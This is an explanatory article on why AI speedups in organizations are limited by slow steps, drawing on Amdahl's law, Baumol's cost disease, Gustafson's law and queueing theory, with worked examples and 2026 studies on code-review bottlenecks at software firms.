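# Bottleneck arguments about organizations that use AI: Amdahl's law, Baumol's cost disease and the limits of faster work

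## The claim that slow steps set the pace

Bottleneck arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) concern organizations whose work passes through several steps before anyone can use the result. AI may greatly speed up some steps, but the remaining ones, such as a manager's approval, a meeting between departments or a test on a physical machine, may then set the pace, so that the product, permit or policy arrives only a little sooner. Computer scientists, queueing theorists and economists each have a version of this argument. Most versions are older than modern AI, and they put limits on different things.

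Environmental permitting in the United States suggests how much time AI can save on one step. *The Work Before the Work*, an article on AI in permitting, retells a case from the engineering firm Jacobs, in which a federal project drew 2,600 public comments. Sorting them the usual way takes four people four weeks. With the firm's AI system, it took four hours of data management and another hour or two to run the software. Whether the permit itself came weeks sooner depends on what else the agency had to finish first. AI doesn't save this much time on every step. When OpenAI and a federally funded permitting project asked 19 experts to assess AI agents (programs that carry out longer tasks with little supervision) on drafting environmental reviews, the experts estimated that the agents could save up to about 15% of drafting time.

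Government rules are a similar case. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini model. Staff remembered a presenter saying that a proposed rule could be ready in minutes or even seconds. The department's target was 30 days from the idea to a complete draft, ready for the White House office that reviews regulations. That office's review comes after the 30 days, usually followed by public comment, and faster drafting does not directly shorten either.

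### A product change that takes 100 days

A hypothetical firm wants to change one of its products. The work takes 100 working days, or 20 weeks, and each step starts when the previous one ends.

| Step | Working days | With drafting ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis and drafting | 40 | 4 |
| Internal review | 15 | 15 |
| Meetings between departments | 15 | 15 |
| Waiting for sign-off | 10 | 10 |
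| Physical test | 20 | 20 |
| **Total** | **100** | **64** |

A sign-off is a required approval by someone who has the authority to stop the work and answers for the result. Cycle time is the time from the start of a piece of work to its completion, including waiting. If analysis and drafting take 40 days of a 100-day cycle, AI that makes them ten times as fast cuts the cycle time to 64 days. Even if they took no time, 60 days would remain.

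Drafting that used to take eight weeks now takes less than one, which completely changes the job for the people who write the drafts. The customer's wait falls from twenty weeks to about thirteen. Most firms would welcome that improvement, but it is far less than tenfold.

The example assumes that the slow share, the fraction of the original cycle time taken by steps that AI does not speed up, is 60%. In a real organization it could be 10% or 95%, and someone has to measure it. The slow 60 days are spread over four steps, so fixing any one of them saves at most 20 days. The ten days of waiting for sign-off may include only an hour of reading, with the document sitting in somebody's inbox the rest of the time.

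### What "faster" can mean

So far "faster" has meant a shorter cycle time for one piece of work. An organization may care more about throughput, the number of pieces it completes per unit of time, and the same change can affect the two quite differently.

Suppose the firm has one drafting team and one test rig. Each handles one product change at a time, while the other steps can take several at once. Before AI, the team finishes a draft every 40 days, so the firm completes one change every 40 days, though each change takes 100 days from start to finish. Drafting is the bottleneck, the step whose speed or capacity limits the whole process, so speeding up other steps gains little. The rig needs only 20 days per change, so it is idle half the time.

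If drafting becomes ten times as fast, the team can produce a draft every 4 days, but the rig still needs 20 days for each change, so the firm completes one change every 20 days. Throughput has doubled, and the bottleneck has moved from the drafting team to the rig. The cycle time falls to 64 days if the team limits its output to the rig's pace. If it sends out a draft every 4 days instead, the line in front of the rig grows by four drafts every 20 days. A second rig would double throughput again, but the cycle time would stay at 64 days.

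"Faster" can also mean that an organization, or a whole economy, produces more value in a given time, which a count of finished pieces does not measure. If the firm completes twice as many product changes, but customers strongly wanted only the first few, the value of its output less than doubles. The economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, makes this point with computers. A desktop machine now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Economists call such a task a weak link. Production requires it, so its scarcity limits total output however plentiful everything else becomes. The blog Conversable Economist (2026), in a summary of Jones's essay, applies the same reasoning to software. Software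 spending is about 2% of the US economy, so even if all software were free, total output would rise, but growth would be nowhere near unlimited.

Each argument concerns one or more of these meanings. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, concerns cycle time. Queueing theory concerns both cycle time and throughput, because the wait in front of a reviewer depends on how much work arrives. *Queue & AI* (2026) examines what happens to time saved on individual tasks when the work competes for scarce human attention and some of it has to be redone. William Baumol's analysis of slow-growing services, and the weak-link models that economists have built since, concern the value of output. These measures are easy to confuse, but a rise in throughput doesn't show that cycle time has fallen. A firm may complete twice as much work as last year while each piece takes almost as long as before.

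### Two papers from 1967

In April 1967, Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, gave a conference paper disputing the idea that the future of computing lay in joining many processors together. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were for managing data, or "housekeeping", and that these apparently had to run in sequence. A specialized machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. On those figures, extra processors could make a computer at most five to seven times as fast. The paper contains no equations, and the formula now called Amdahl's law is a later restatement of its argument.

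Two months later Baumol, an economist at Princeton, published *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), an article about why city budgets keep rising. It divides the economy into activities where output per hour grows steadily, such as manufacturing, and activities where it hardly grows, such as teaching and live music. A half-hour horn quintet takes five players a total of two and a half hours of labor, and audiences don't want it played faster. Since wages in the two kinds of activity rise together over time, the concert grows more expensive relative to manufactured goods, an effect economists call the cost disease. If people keep wanting both in the same proportions, a growing share of the labor force moves into the slow activities.

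Baumol's horn quintet example involves no delays or queues. He wrote about cost and labor across an economy over decades, while Amdahl wrote about the running time of a single computation. In both arguments, improving one part shifts the limit to the part that did not improve. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) applied Baumol's argument to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, suggesting that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential but hard to improve.

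### The argument in 2026

The most substantial recent evidence on organizations comes from software firms. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools earlier with firms that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted AI agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests (proposed code changes submitted for review before merging) rose by 23%. But the number of work items that firms completed and put into use did not rise by a statistically significant amount. Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review, where reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments and a larger share of changes needed revision.

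This result is about throughput. The estimate for completed work is slightly positive, and the data rule out only a rise of more than 12%, so a gain of 5% or 10% is still possible. In *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, the software blogger Chris Woodruff (2026) describes a November update that extends the data to 445 million events at 655 firms.

A firm can make a large gain even when review is a bottleneck. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company whose management had ordered it to double productivity with AI. The study concludes that human attention and judgment became the new bottleneck, but that the target was eventually within reach, partly because people changed how they reviewed. Marketing may be having more trouble. A July commentary in Fortune (2026) describes companies that produce campaign material faster than ever but take longer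 to release campaigns because of approvals, handoffs and compliance reviews. The commentary is one writer's impression of several industries and deserves much less weight than the software data.

### Four premises

Put as a chain of reasoning, the argument runs:

1. The work needs several steps.
2. AI speeds up only some of them.
3. The organization cannot skip the other steps, replace them or run them in parallel.
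4. So the gain from AI has a ceiling.

Line 4 is the conclusion, and it follows arithmetically from the other three. In the product example, the cycle time cannot fall below 60 days. How much this limit matters depends on the share of the time the slow steps take. If they took 5 days out of 100, the maximum speedup would be twentyfold, which would satisfy most managers. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, presents its own version of the calculation as a warning against careless extrapolation from one fast step, and explicitly not as a case against broad productivity gains from AI.

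Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. Premise 2 describes AI at a given date, and it holds for most organizations today, though AI is speeding up more and more steps. Most of the dispute is over premise 3, and the product example shows why it matters, because the organization can shorten the cycle time without better AI. With fast drafting, the cycle time is 64 days. If one manager decides what the departments used to settle in meetings, it drops to 49 days. If the organization instead keeps the meetings but runs the physical test at the same time as the review, the meetings and the sign-off, it drops to 44 days, because the 20-day test fits within the 40 days those three steps take. With both changes, it drops to 29 days.

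These changes have drawbacks. Someone now approves a product before the test results are in, and the sales department may hear of a decision too late to object. Firms often have reasons for the order of their steps, and premise 3 is strongest where those reasons are good.

The order of steps can make the time saved even smaller than the simple sum suggests. Cycle time depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that a faster draft saves no time if the old draft was ready before a fixed review slot anyway. If the departments in the example meet once a quarter, a draft that clears review on day 19 may go to the same meeting as one that clears it on day 55.

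Much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers is about how far premise 3 holds for a whole economy. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, contrasts economists' papers, which suggest output would be only 4% higher by 2040, with the views of AI researchers and executives, who expect large effects within decades or even years. Coey attributes most of the gap to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks, and objects that a leading growth model treats innovation as improving all tasks generically. In practice, more money goes into removing bottlenecks that cost more.

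Neither Amdahl nor Baumol, in their 1967 papers, treated the slow part as permanent. Amdahl remarked that computer designers had overcome one obstacle after another, though it was hard to foresee how they would overcome the next. Baumol called the division between the two kinds of activity "a matter of degree" and noted that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance. Broadcasting gave many listeners an acceptable alternative without making the quintet any quicker to play. Replacement usually works this way, and a study of how fast musicians play would have missed it.

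Writers who see bottlenecks in AI-assisted work today often expect them to pass. *Amdahl's law and agentic coding*, a blog post on slow review and deployment in software, calls them "probably temporary growing pains". *The Consensus Bottleneck*, another post, is more pessimistic about large firms. It argues that so many people there can block a decision that code written in a day may take months to deploy, and it doubts that such firms will reform themselves. It expects them to lose much of their business to new firms that have AI agents in their meetings or managers who can decide alone. Alex Imas, who works on the economics of AI at Google DeepMind, likewise argues that the visible transformation may come once AI agents become good at coordinating with one another, an ability that most benchmarks do not yet track. If new firms do take over, premise 3 could be true of nearly every large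 firm in an industry and still be false of the industry as a whole, because customers would buy from the new firms instead.

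## Amdahl's law: the ceiling on time saved

In the product example, faster drafting could never bring the cycle time below 60 days. Amdahl's law is the general form of that calculation. Let f be the fraction of the original cycle time that AI speeds up, and let s be the factor by which it does so. The rest, 1 − f, is the slow share. If the original cycle takes one unit of time, the slow steps still take 1 − f after AI arrives, while the others take f/s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the speedup:

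speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

As s grows, f/s shrinks toward zero and the speedup approaches a ceiling of 1 / (1 − f), where 1 − f is the share of the original time spent on work that doesn't get faster.

Analysis and drafting take 40 of the 100 days, so f is 0.4. If AI makes them 20 times as fast, they take 2 days and the whole cycle takes 62, a speedup of 1.61. The ceiling is 100/60, or 1.67, so the firm already has nearly all the speedup possible from faster analysis and drafting. Going from 10 times as fast to 20 saves only 2 days, whereas the first doubling, from 40 days to 20, saves 20. Amdahl saw the same pattern in computers and wrote that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much.

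A speedup is easy to confuse with a percentage of time saved. *Amdahl's law and agentic coding* gives the example of a recipe with 15 minutes of chopping and 45 of roasting. Using pre-cut vegetables replaces the chopping with one minute of tipping them onto a pan, so dinner takes 46 minutes instead of 60. That is 23% less time, or a speedup of 1.30.

The ceiling rises quickly once the slow share is small:

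| Slow share | Speedup if the other steps are 20 times as fast | Speedup if they are 100 times as fast | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.61 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 20% | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 10.3 | 16.8 | 20 |

With a slow share of 60%, AI that is 100 times as fast saves little more time than AI that is 20 times as fast, and an error of five percentage points in the slow share moves the ceiling only a little. Both differences matter a great deal when the slow share is 5%. If the true figure is 10% instead, the ceiling is half as high. Predicting a tenfold gain for an organization therefore requires a much more precise estimate of the slow share than predicting a 50% gain.

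### Sound arithmetic, uncertain inputs

The formula follows from the definition of the slow share, so no experiment could refute it. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, which models how much human effort AI-assisted work requires, Liang (2026) calls Amdahl's law "ultimately just algebra", but adds that it changed how engineers designed processors. People who disagree about AI's effect on organizations differ over what to put into the formula. They may also doubt its assumption that extra drafting can never make up for a missing test. Economists use the elasticity of substitution (σ) to measure how easily one input can replace another.

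The slow share is the hardest input to establish. *AI's most important number has never been measured*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, starts from a study in which observers followed 57 American physicians for 430 hours. The physicians spent 27% of the day face to face with patients. If that part had to stay as it was and everything else took no time, the work could go at most 3.7 times as fast. The essay rejects figures of this kind because timing physicians' work doesn't show how much of it their patients needed. Some of the contact time may be customary rather than necessary, and some of the paperwork may be pointless, in which case a hospital could abolish it without any AI. The true slow share could therefore be higher or lower than 27%. The same objection applies to any slow share taken from time records, including most of those in debates about AI.

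### Hours worked and elapsed time

Records of hours worked are easy to get, so people often use them to estimate the slow share. Mike Loukides, writing for the technology publisher O'Reilly in 2025, put coding at about 20% of a software developer's job and concluded that even instant, perfect code would bring only a "20% speedup". (Saving 20% of the time is a speedup of 1.25.) This is a reasonable estimate for the developer's working hours but a poor guide to when customers get the software, because a change that takes two days to write may wait two weeks for a reviewer and a release date.

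The gap can be very large. Suppose the 40 days of drafting in the product example contain 320 hours of work, while the other 60 days contain only 40. Drafting is then 89% of the hours worked, which gives a ceiling of nine, but only 40% of the elapsed time, which gives a ceiling of 1.67. The firm could eventually use a ninth as much labor on each product change, but the customer's wait would fall by 40% at most.

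Lashkevich, Milani and colleagues (2022), in *Why am I Waiting?*, developed a way to trace delays to their causes from computer records and tried it on a manufacturing process with 225 cases and 24 kinds of activity. Processing made up 6.81% of the total time, and waiting made up the rest. If every machine and worker had become infinitely fast, the total time would have fallen by less than 7%, a speedup of about 1.07.

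Most of the waiting had little to do with how fast anyone worked. About 57% of it occurred while the worker or machine was off duty, and another 22% while items accumulated to be processed as a batch. Only 4% occurred because the worker or machine was busy with earlier work. The researchers calculated that removing the off-duty waits alone would raise processing's share of the total time to 14.62% and cut the total by more than half. The data come from one factory, and the totals add up activities that sometimes overlapped, so they are not exactly a cycle time. Still, an office that wanted to know how AI could affect its delivery dates would learn more from a log like this than from a survey of how its staff spend their day.

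### A slow share that changes

The slow share describes one process at one date, and it rises as the other steps get faster. Once drafting is 20 times as fast, the slow steps take 60 of the remaining 62 days, or 97%. Cutting drafting time to zero would then save only two more days, while cutting the sign-off from ten days to five would save five. Managers who notice this have a good reason to try to speed up the slow steps, and AI may help there too.

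*One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) gives a version of the law for several steps with different speedups. It divides each step's share of the original time by that step's speedup, adds the results, and divides one by the sum to get the total speedup. If drafting becomes 20 times as fast while internal review and meetings become twice as fast, the product change takes 2 + 7.5 + 7.5 + 10 + 20 = 47 days. The speedup is 2.13, well above the ceiling of 1.67, which assumed that only drafting changed. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) argues similarly that a fixed division into serial and parallel work no longer fits computers that combine many kinds of specialized hardware.

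Microsoft is trying to speed up the steps other than coding in its own software development. In *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems*, Pavlenko, Crivat and colleagues (2026) report that making coding ten times as productive only modestly improves the whole process from idea to running software, which they call an Amdahl's law effect. They respond with a set of AI systems that also choose what to improve, prepare changes for review and handle failures after release. One team using part of this system produced 0.35 pull requests per engineer-hour, which the researchers estimate is 4.7 times the rate of manual development.

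That figure covers tasks with a measurable goal, such as making a program use less memory, which suit automation unusually well. It seems to leave out the 57% of the team's time that went into building the tools and connecting them to code. With that time included, the advantage would be roughly twofold, though much of the building may not need repeating. Pull requests also still have to pass review, which Pavlenko and colleagues describe as a mostly open problem. They have only anecdotal evidence that their AI reviewers shorten review.

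An organization can also shrink the slow share without making any step faster. *Data-Driven Heuristic-Guided Business Process Redesign* (Sai, Winter and Dijkman, 2026) describes a system that searches the log of a business process for standard improvements, such as dropping a redundant step or running two steps in parallel. A language model then checks whether each change makes sense and combines those that do into a plan. In simulations based on two real logs of applications moving through an organization, the average completion time fell by 61.5% in one process, from 24.0 hours to 9.2, and by 8.7% in the other.

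Most of the larger reduction came from handling applications as they arrived instead of in batches. The staff in the simulation were about as busy as before, so the time saved was waiting time. The result depends on the simulation's accuracy, and the researchers had to add the batch waits to the original process themselves, as timers set to the average interval in the log. The log also contains no legal or compliance rules, so a step that looks redundant may be compulsory, and Sai and colleagues want an expert to check every plan before anyone uses it. In the process with the smaller gain, some applications got through the early steps faster but reached the next one after closing time and waited until the following workday.

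In *Between Spark and Silicon*, Zihao Wang makes a similar calculation for hardware design. Wang supposes that writing a candidate chip design takes 20% of the time needed to get a change accepted, and that checking and coordination take the rest. With an AI generator that writes designs 20 times as fast, changes would be accepted only 1.235 times as fast, and no generator, however fast, could raise that above 1.25. Wang does not offer the 20% as an estimate of real projects.

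Wang then lets the slow share of the work vary. Verification, the tests and proofs that show the design still works, takes 70 of the original 100 units of time. If a change affects only a small part of the chip and engineers can reuse three-quarters of the verification, the total falls from 81 units with the generator alone to 32.5, including 4 units for record-keeping. That is a speedup of 3.08 with the same generator. If the change affects the whole chip, engineers must repeat all of the verification, and the added record-keeping reduces the speedup to 1.18, slightly worse than with the generator alone. Wang stresses that real workflows are not serial and recommends measuring them by recording when each task started and which tasks had to wait for others, instead of adding up running times.

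### Steps that run in parallel

The cycle time is the sum of the steps' durations only if each step begins when the previous one ends. When some steps overlap, the cycle time is the length of the critical path.

Suppose the firm runs the 20-day physical test alongside internal review and meetings, which together take 30 days. The sign-off still comes last, so nobody has to approve a product without seeing the test results. The cycle time is now:

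drafting + the longer of (review and meetings) and (test) + sign-off

Before AI, the cycle takes 40 + 30 + 10 = 80 days. The steps still add up to 100 days, but 20 of those days overlap with review and meetings. If drafting becomes 20 times as fast, the cycle takes 2 + 30 + 10 = 42 days, a speedup of 1.90. An analyst who added up the steps and used f = 0.4 would have predicted 1.61. The correct fraction is 40 out of 80, because only time on the critical path affects the length of the cycle.

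Now the firm cuts review and meetings from 30 days to 10 in total. The cycle falls to 32 days, not the 22 the firm might expect, because the test still takes 20 days and is now on the critical path. Only the first ten days cut from review and meetings shortened the cycle. A faster test rig would have saved no time before this change, but now a rig that needs only 10 days would bring the cycle down to 22.

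So Amdahl's formula works for overlapping steps only as long as the same chain remains the longest. If another chain becomes the longest, someone has to work out the path again. The example also leaves out a risk of overlapping steps. If the internal review changes the design halfway through the test, the firm may have to restart the test and lose most or all of the 20 days it expected to save.

### Gustafson's reply: more speed, larger problems

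In computing, the most influential objection to Amdahl's law concerns the amount of work. By the 1980s many engineers took the law as proof that machines with thousands of processors were pointless. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (Denning, 1988) recounts that in 1986 Alan Karp of IBM offered $100 to anyone who could design a practical program that ran more than 200 times as fast on a parallel computer as on a single processor. Under Amdahl's law, a 200-fold limit corresponds to a slow share of half a percent, so the challenge implied that a practical program could hardly have a smaller one.

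Two years later, *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. The programs simulated stress in a beam, waves on a surface and the flow of an unstable fluid. Their sequential parts took 0.4% to 0.8% of the running time on a single processor. Amdahl's formula would therefore limit their speedup on this machine to about 110 to 200.

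Gustafson's team had not kept the problem the same size. Scientists who get a faster computer rarely run last year's simulation in a fraction of a second, Gustafson argued. They choose a finer grid or simulate more steps, and let the program run about as long as it did before. It is then more realistic to hold the running time constant and ask how much more work gets done. Loading the program and other sequential parts take the same time however large the simulation is, so nearly all the extra work can run in parallel. The formula, which Gustafson credits to a Sandia colleague, E. Barsis, starts from the time spent on the new machine:

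scaled speedup = slow fraction + fast fraction × s

The firm could keep its 100-day schedule and spend all 40 drafting days working with AI at 20 times the old speed. It would get what used to be 800 days' worth of analysis, perhaps twenty versions of the product instead of one. Without AI, that analysis and the 60 days of other steps would have taken 860 days. The scaled speedup is 0.6 + 0.4 × 20 = 8.6, compared with 1.61 by Amdahl's formula.

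Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, argued that the two laws are identical and that the quarrel between their supporters was a misunderstanding. The firm's example supports this, because Gustafson changed the workload and therefore the slow share. In the larger project, the slow steps would have taken 60 of 860 days under the old method, a slow share of 7%. With that share and s = 20, Amdahl's formula also gives 8.6.

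An organization can use AI this way, but the firm that studies twenty versions still takes 100 days to deliver the product. It could have delivered one version in 62 days, or done four times the old amount of analysis and delivered in 68. A permit agency that did the same might examine many more alternatives and reach a better decision, but the applicant would wait as long as before. Gustafson's argument is that more work can be done in the same time. That may be all that matters to a research group, but it is little use to a company waiting for permission to build.

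More analysis can shorten the wait indirectly if it prevents repeated work. Suppose a product test takes 20 days, and half of all tests fail and must be repeated. Each product then needs two tests on average, or 40 days. If better analysis cuts the failure rate to one in five, the average falls to 1.25 tests, or 25 days, which saves 15 days per product. The argument then depends on whether AI's extra output improves the product, and nobody can tell that from the amount of output.

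Gustafson's assumption that the slow parts stay the same size is also much less safe in an organization than in a computer. A program loads once however large the simulation is, but a reviewer has to read every design that comes in. In Liang's model, the effort of specifying what is wanted, checking the output and correcting errors grows in proportion to the output. Liang assumes this proportional growth instead of proving it, and allows for exceptions such as software with automatic tests or mathematics with machine-checked proofs, where the effort of checking may hardly grow at all. Liang also accepts Gustafson's point for routine work, where people can use AI to do more in the same time.

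If every slow step in the product example grew with the amount of drafting, the twenty versions would take 1,240 days with AI and 2,000 without. The speedup would again be 1.61, as Amdahl's law predicts. If only internal review grew, from 15 days to 300, the speedup would be about 3. These calculations leave out time spent waiting for review, which can add further delay when drafts arrive faster than reviewers can read them.

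Some software developers describe much the same pattern. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports interviews with 20 people who build AI agents for software engineering. Sixteen said that such agents had made writing their software faster, and none reported a slowdown. Yet the study concludes that development as a whole did not get shorter. The teams went through more rounds of changes, and their effort moved from coding to reviewing and evaluating what the agents did. These are the impressions of a small group of enthusiasts who build such tools themselves, so the study cannot show how common the pattern is. It does suggest that some teams use the extra speed to do more work, as Gustafson's scientists did, but that the slow part of the teams' work grows, unlike the scientists'.

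## Review queues: when faster drafting lengthens the wait

Amdahl's law treats the length of each slow step as fixed. In the product example, internal review takes 15 days whether the drafting team sends in one draft a month or one a day. In practice, review time depends on how much other work the reviewers have. If AI lets writers finish more drafts, the same reviewers receive more work, and every draft may wait longer.

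How much longer depends on utilization, the demand on a reviewer or team divided by its capacity. Suppose a reviewer can handle 10 drafts a day on average. If 6 arrive, utilization is 60%. The simplest model in queueing theory assumes that drafts arrive at random, that one person reads them in order, and that some take much longer to read than others. On these assumptions:

average time in review = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

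Capacity and arrivals are in drafts per day. The result is in days and includes both the wait and the reading, which takes a tenth of a day on average.

| Drafts arriving per day | Utilization | Average time in review | Average number of drafts in review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 0.25 days | 1.5 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 10 | 100% | grows without limit | grows without limit |

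Going from 6 drafts a day to 9 raises the reviewer's workload by half but quadruples the time each draft spends in review. The reviewer still has a tenth of the day free, but can't save the idle hours of a quiet morning for the five drafts that arrive after lunch. At 10 drafts a day, the reviewer has no free time to catch up after a busy spell, and the line keeps growing.

Faster drafting can therefore make the whole process slower. Suppose six writers each finish one draft a day, and each draft then spends a quarter of a day in review, for a total of 1.25 days. AI then cuts the writing time by a third, so the reviewer receives nine drafts a day instead of six. Each draft now takes two-thirds of a day to write but a full day to get through review, which raises the total to 1.67 days. If review had stayed at a quarter of a day, as Amdahl's law assumes, the total would have fallen to 0.92 days.

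The firm does get 50% more drafts through, so whether the longer wait is a problem depends on whether it wanted more drafts or faster ones. It could have had the 0.92-day turnaround by holding the writers to six drafts a day and leaving a third of their time unused, or by asking them to help with reviewing. If AI doubles the writers' speed, 12 drafts arrive each day and the reviewer finishes 10. After 50 working days, about 100 drafts are waiting, and a new one waits ten days.

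The management writer Eliyahu Goldratt argued in his theory of constraints that one bottleneck at a time sets the throughput of a whole process, so saving an hour at any other step does not increase output. He advised managers to find the bottleneck, get as much out of it as they can, hold the other steps to its pace, add capacity if it still falls short, and then look for the next one. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026), a review of 67 sources on AI coding tools, applies the theory to code review.

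Real queues rarely grow forever, because the organization hires another reviewer, writers stop submitting small changes, or reviewers read less carefully. Reading less carefully takes the least effort of the three and is the hardest to see from outside.

### Uneven work and rework

In *Queue & AI*, Silvia Bartolucci and Pierpaolo Vivo show that AI can lengthen the wait even when the amount of incoming work stays the same. Their model describes a team that handles tasks such as support cases, legal files or code changes. People can do each task entirely by hand or check an AI draft. Some errors get past the check and come back to the same team as rework.

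The model uses the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, a classical result for queues in which work arrives at random and tasks can vary in length in any way:

average wait = (ρ / (1 − ρ)) × ((1 + c²) / 2) × average task time

Here ρ is utilization, and c² measures how uneven the task times are (their variance divided by the square of their average). It is 0 if every task takes equally long, and 1 in the reviewer example above. At 90% utilization the first factor is 9, so an average review of a tenth of a day gives a wait of 0.9 days, and adding the review time gives the one day in the table. If every review took the same time, the wait would be half as long.

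Bartolucci and Vivo give an example in which a task takes a person one hour by hand, with little variation (c² = 0.10). With AI, checking a draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error that gets past the check and takes over two hours on average to repair. The average time per task falls to 0.85 hours, while c² rises to 1.25. If a task arrives every two hours on average, the formula gives a wait of 0.55 hours by hand and 0.71 hours with AI. The wait grows because a long repair delays every task that arrives in the meantime, while the half hour saved on an easy task often comes when no other task is waiting.

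With these numbers the effect is small. Including the wait, a task takes 1.55 hours by hand and 1.56 hours with AI. The effect depends heavily on how rare the errors are and how long they take to repair. Suppose one draft in 20 has an error that gets through, and each takes seven hours to repair. The average time spent on a task is still 0.85 hours, but the wait rises to 1.33 hours, and the total is 2.18 hours, about 40% more than by hand. A manager who looked only at average time per task would see the same 15% saving in both cases.

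Bartolucci and Vivo derive the condition under which AI shortens the wait:

(1 + c² with AI) / (1 + c² by hand) < (time by hand / time with AI)² × (spare capacity with AI / spare capacity by hand)

Spare capacity is 1 − ρ. The left side measures how much more uneven the work becomes, and the right side how much unevenness the queue can absorb, given the time saved. In their example, with a task every two hours, the left side is 2.05 and the right side 1.59, so AI lengthens the wait. With nine tasks every ten hours, the right side rises to 3.25, and AI cuts the wait from 4.95 hours to 3.11. The same tool can therefore slow down a team with time to spare but help one close to its limit. In this example, AI starts to shorten the wait when the team would be busy about 76% of the time working by hand.

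If the team cannot keep up by hand, AI can enable it to keep up only if checking plus expected rework takes less time than doing the task by hand. The AI's writing speed does not affect this condition. With 11 one-hour tasks arriving every ten hours, the team would have to send at least 61% of them through AI to stop the queue from growing. With 12, even sending all of them through AI would not be enough.

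The model also suggests that overloaded reviewers have good reason to check less. A minute of checking is worth spending only if it prevents more expected loss than the delay it causes for everything else in the queue. Reviewers should therefore check a draft only if its chance of containing an error exceeds

cost of delay per unit of review time / (effectiveness of checking × loss from a missed error)

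As the queue gets busier, delay does more harm, so the reviewer accepts a higher chance of error before checking a draft. In one calculation, making risky drafts more common raised this threshold from 11% to 33%, so the reviewer would pass a draft with a 30% chance of error without checking it. Busy periods often bring the hardest cases too, in which case reviewers check least when mistakes are most likely.

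This is sensible only if the estimated loss includes harm to customers and other departments. Bartolucci and Vivo give a similar warning about records of working time, which overstate how much time AI saves if its errors become work for people outside the team. Their numbers are illustrations rather than data from a real workplace, and they treat the error rate as fixed although AI systems keep improving. But their model explains why people might check less as volume rises, even if nobody has become lazy.

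### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by Hao He and colleagues, documents such a rise in volume in unusual detail at a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests merged per engineer per month. The paper uses company records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026.

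Developers who adopted AI early were already far more productive than other developers, so simply comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated the benefit. He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. If a developer's output rose by 50% and those coworkers' output rose by 10%, the researchers would attribute only the increase beyond 10% to AI. Statisticians call this a staggered difference-in-differences design, "staggered" because people started using AI at different dates.

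In the months before the order, active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026, ten months after it, they averaged 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Part of that increase came from company-wide changes. Excluding those, He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept rising as the developer used it more.

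The figure is uncertain. Nobody assigned the tools at random, and productive people may use AI more because they have more to do. Two stricter statistical methods give average gains of only about 14% and 18%, and neither is clearly distinguishable from zero by the usual standard. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. That is plausible, but the estimates range widely.

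The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the gain is not explained by developers splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. Still, a count of pull requests does not measure how much customers valued the added code.

The total number of pull requests rose even faster than output per developer, to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. In the simple queue, anyone who had been busy more than half the time would now receive more work than they could finish. The company's reviewers avoided that by changing how they reviewed:

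| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month before and after, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. This resembles the pattern Bartolucci and Vivo predict, though the records do not show whether reviewers chose the safest changes to approve without comment. Late in the period, the company also began letting an automated system approve some pull requests without human review.

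The developers' AI-authored pull requests took about 22% longer from the first saved code to merging or closure than their other pull requests of similar size in the same month. The extra time came after the code was written, mostly between the first human review and the merge. Reviewers left about 9% more comments on them but did not ask for more rounds of revision. The 22% difference is a correlation, since the company itself labeled the pull requests as AI-authored and those changes may have been harder in ways that their size does not show.

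The supplement to the study reports the time within which 90% of the company's merged pull requests were finished, a measure more sensitive to long delays than an average. That figure rose during 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours. It fell in early 2026 mainly because fewer pull requests went through careful human review, rather than because the company had cleared its bottleneck. For pull requests that received a written human comment, the figure was about 63 hours before the surge, peaked at about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026.

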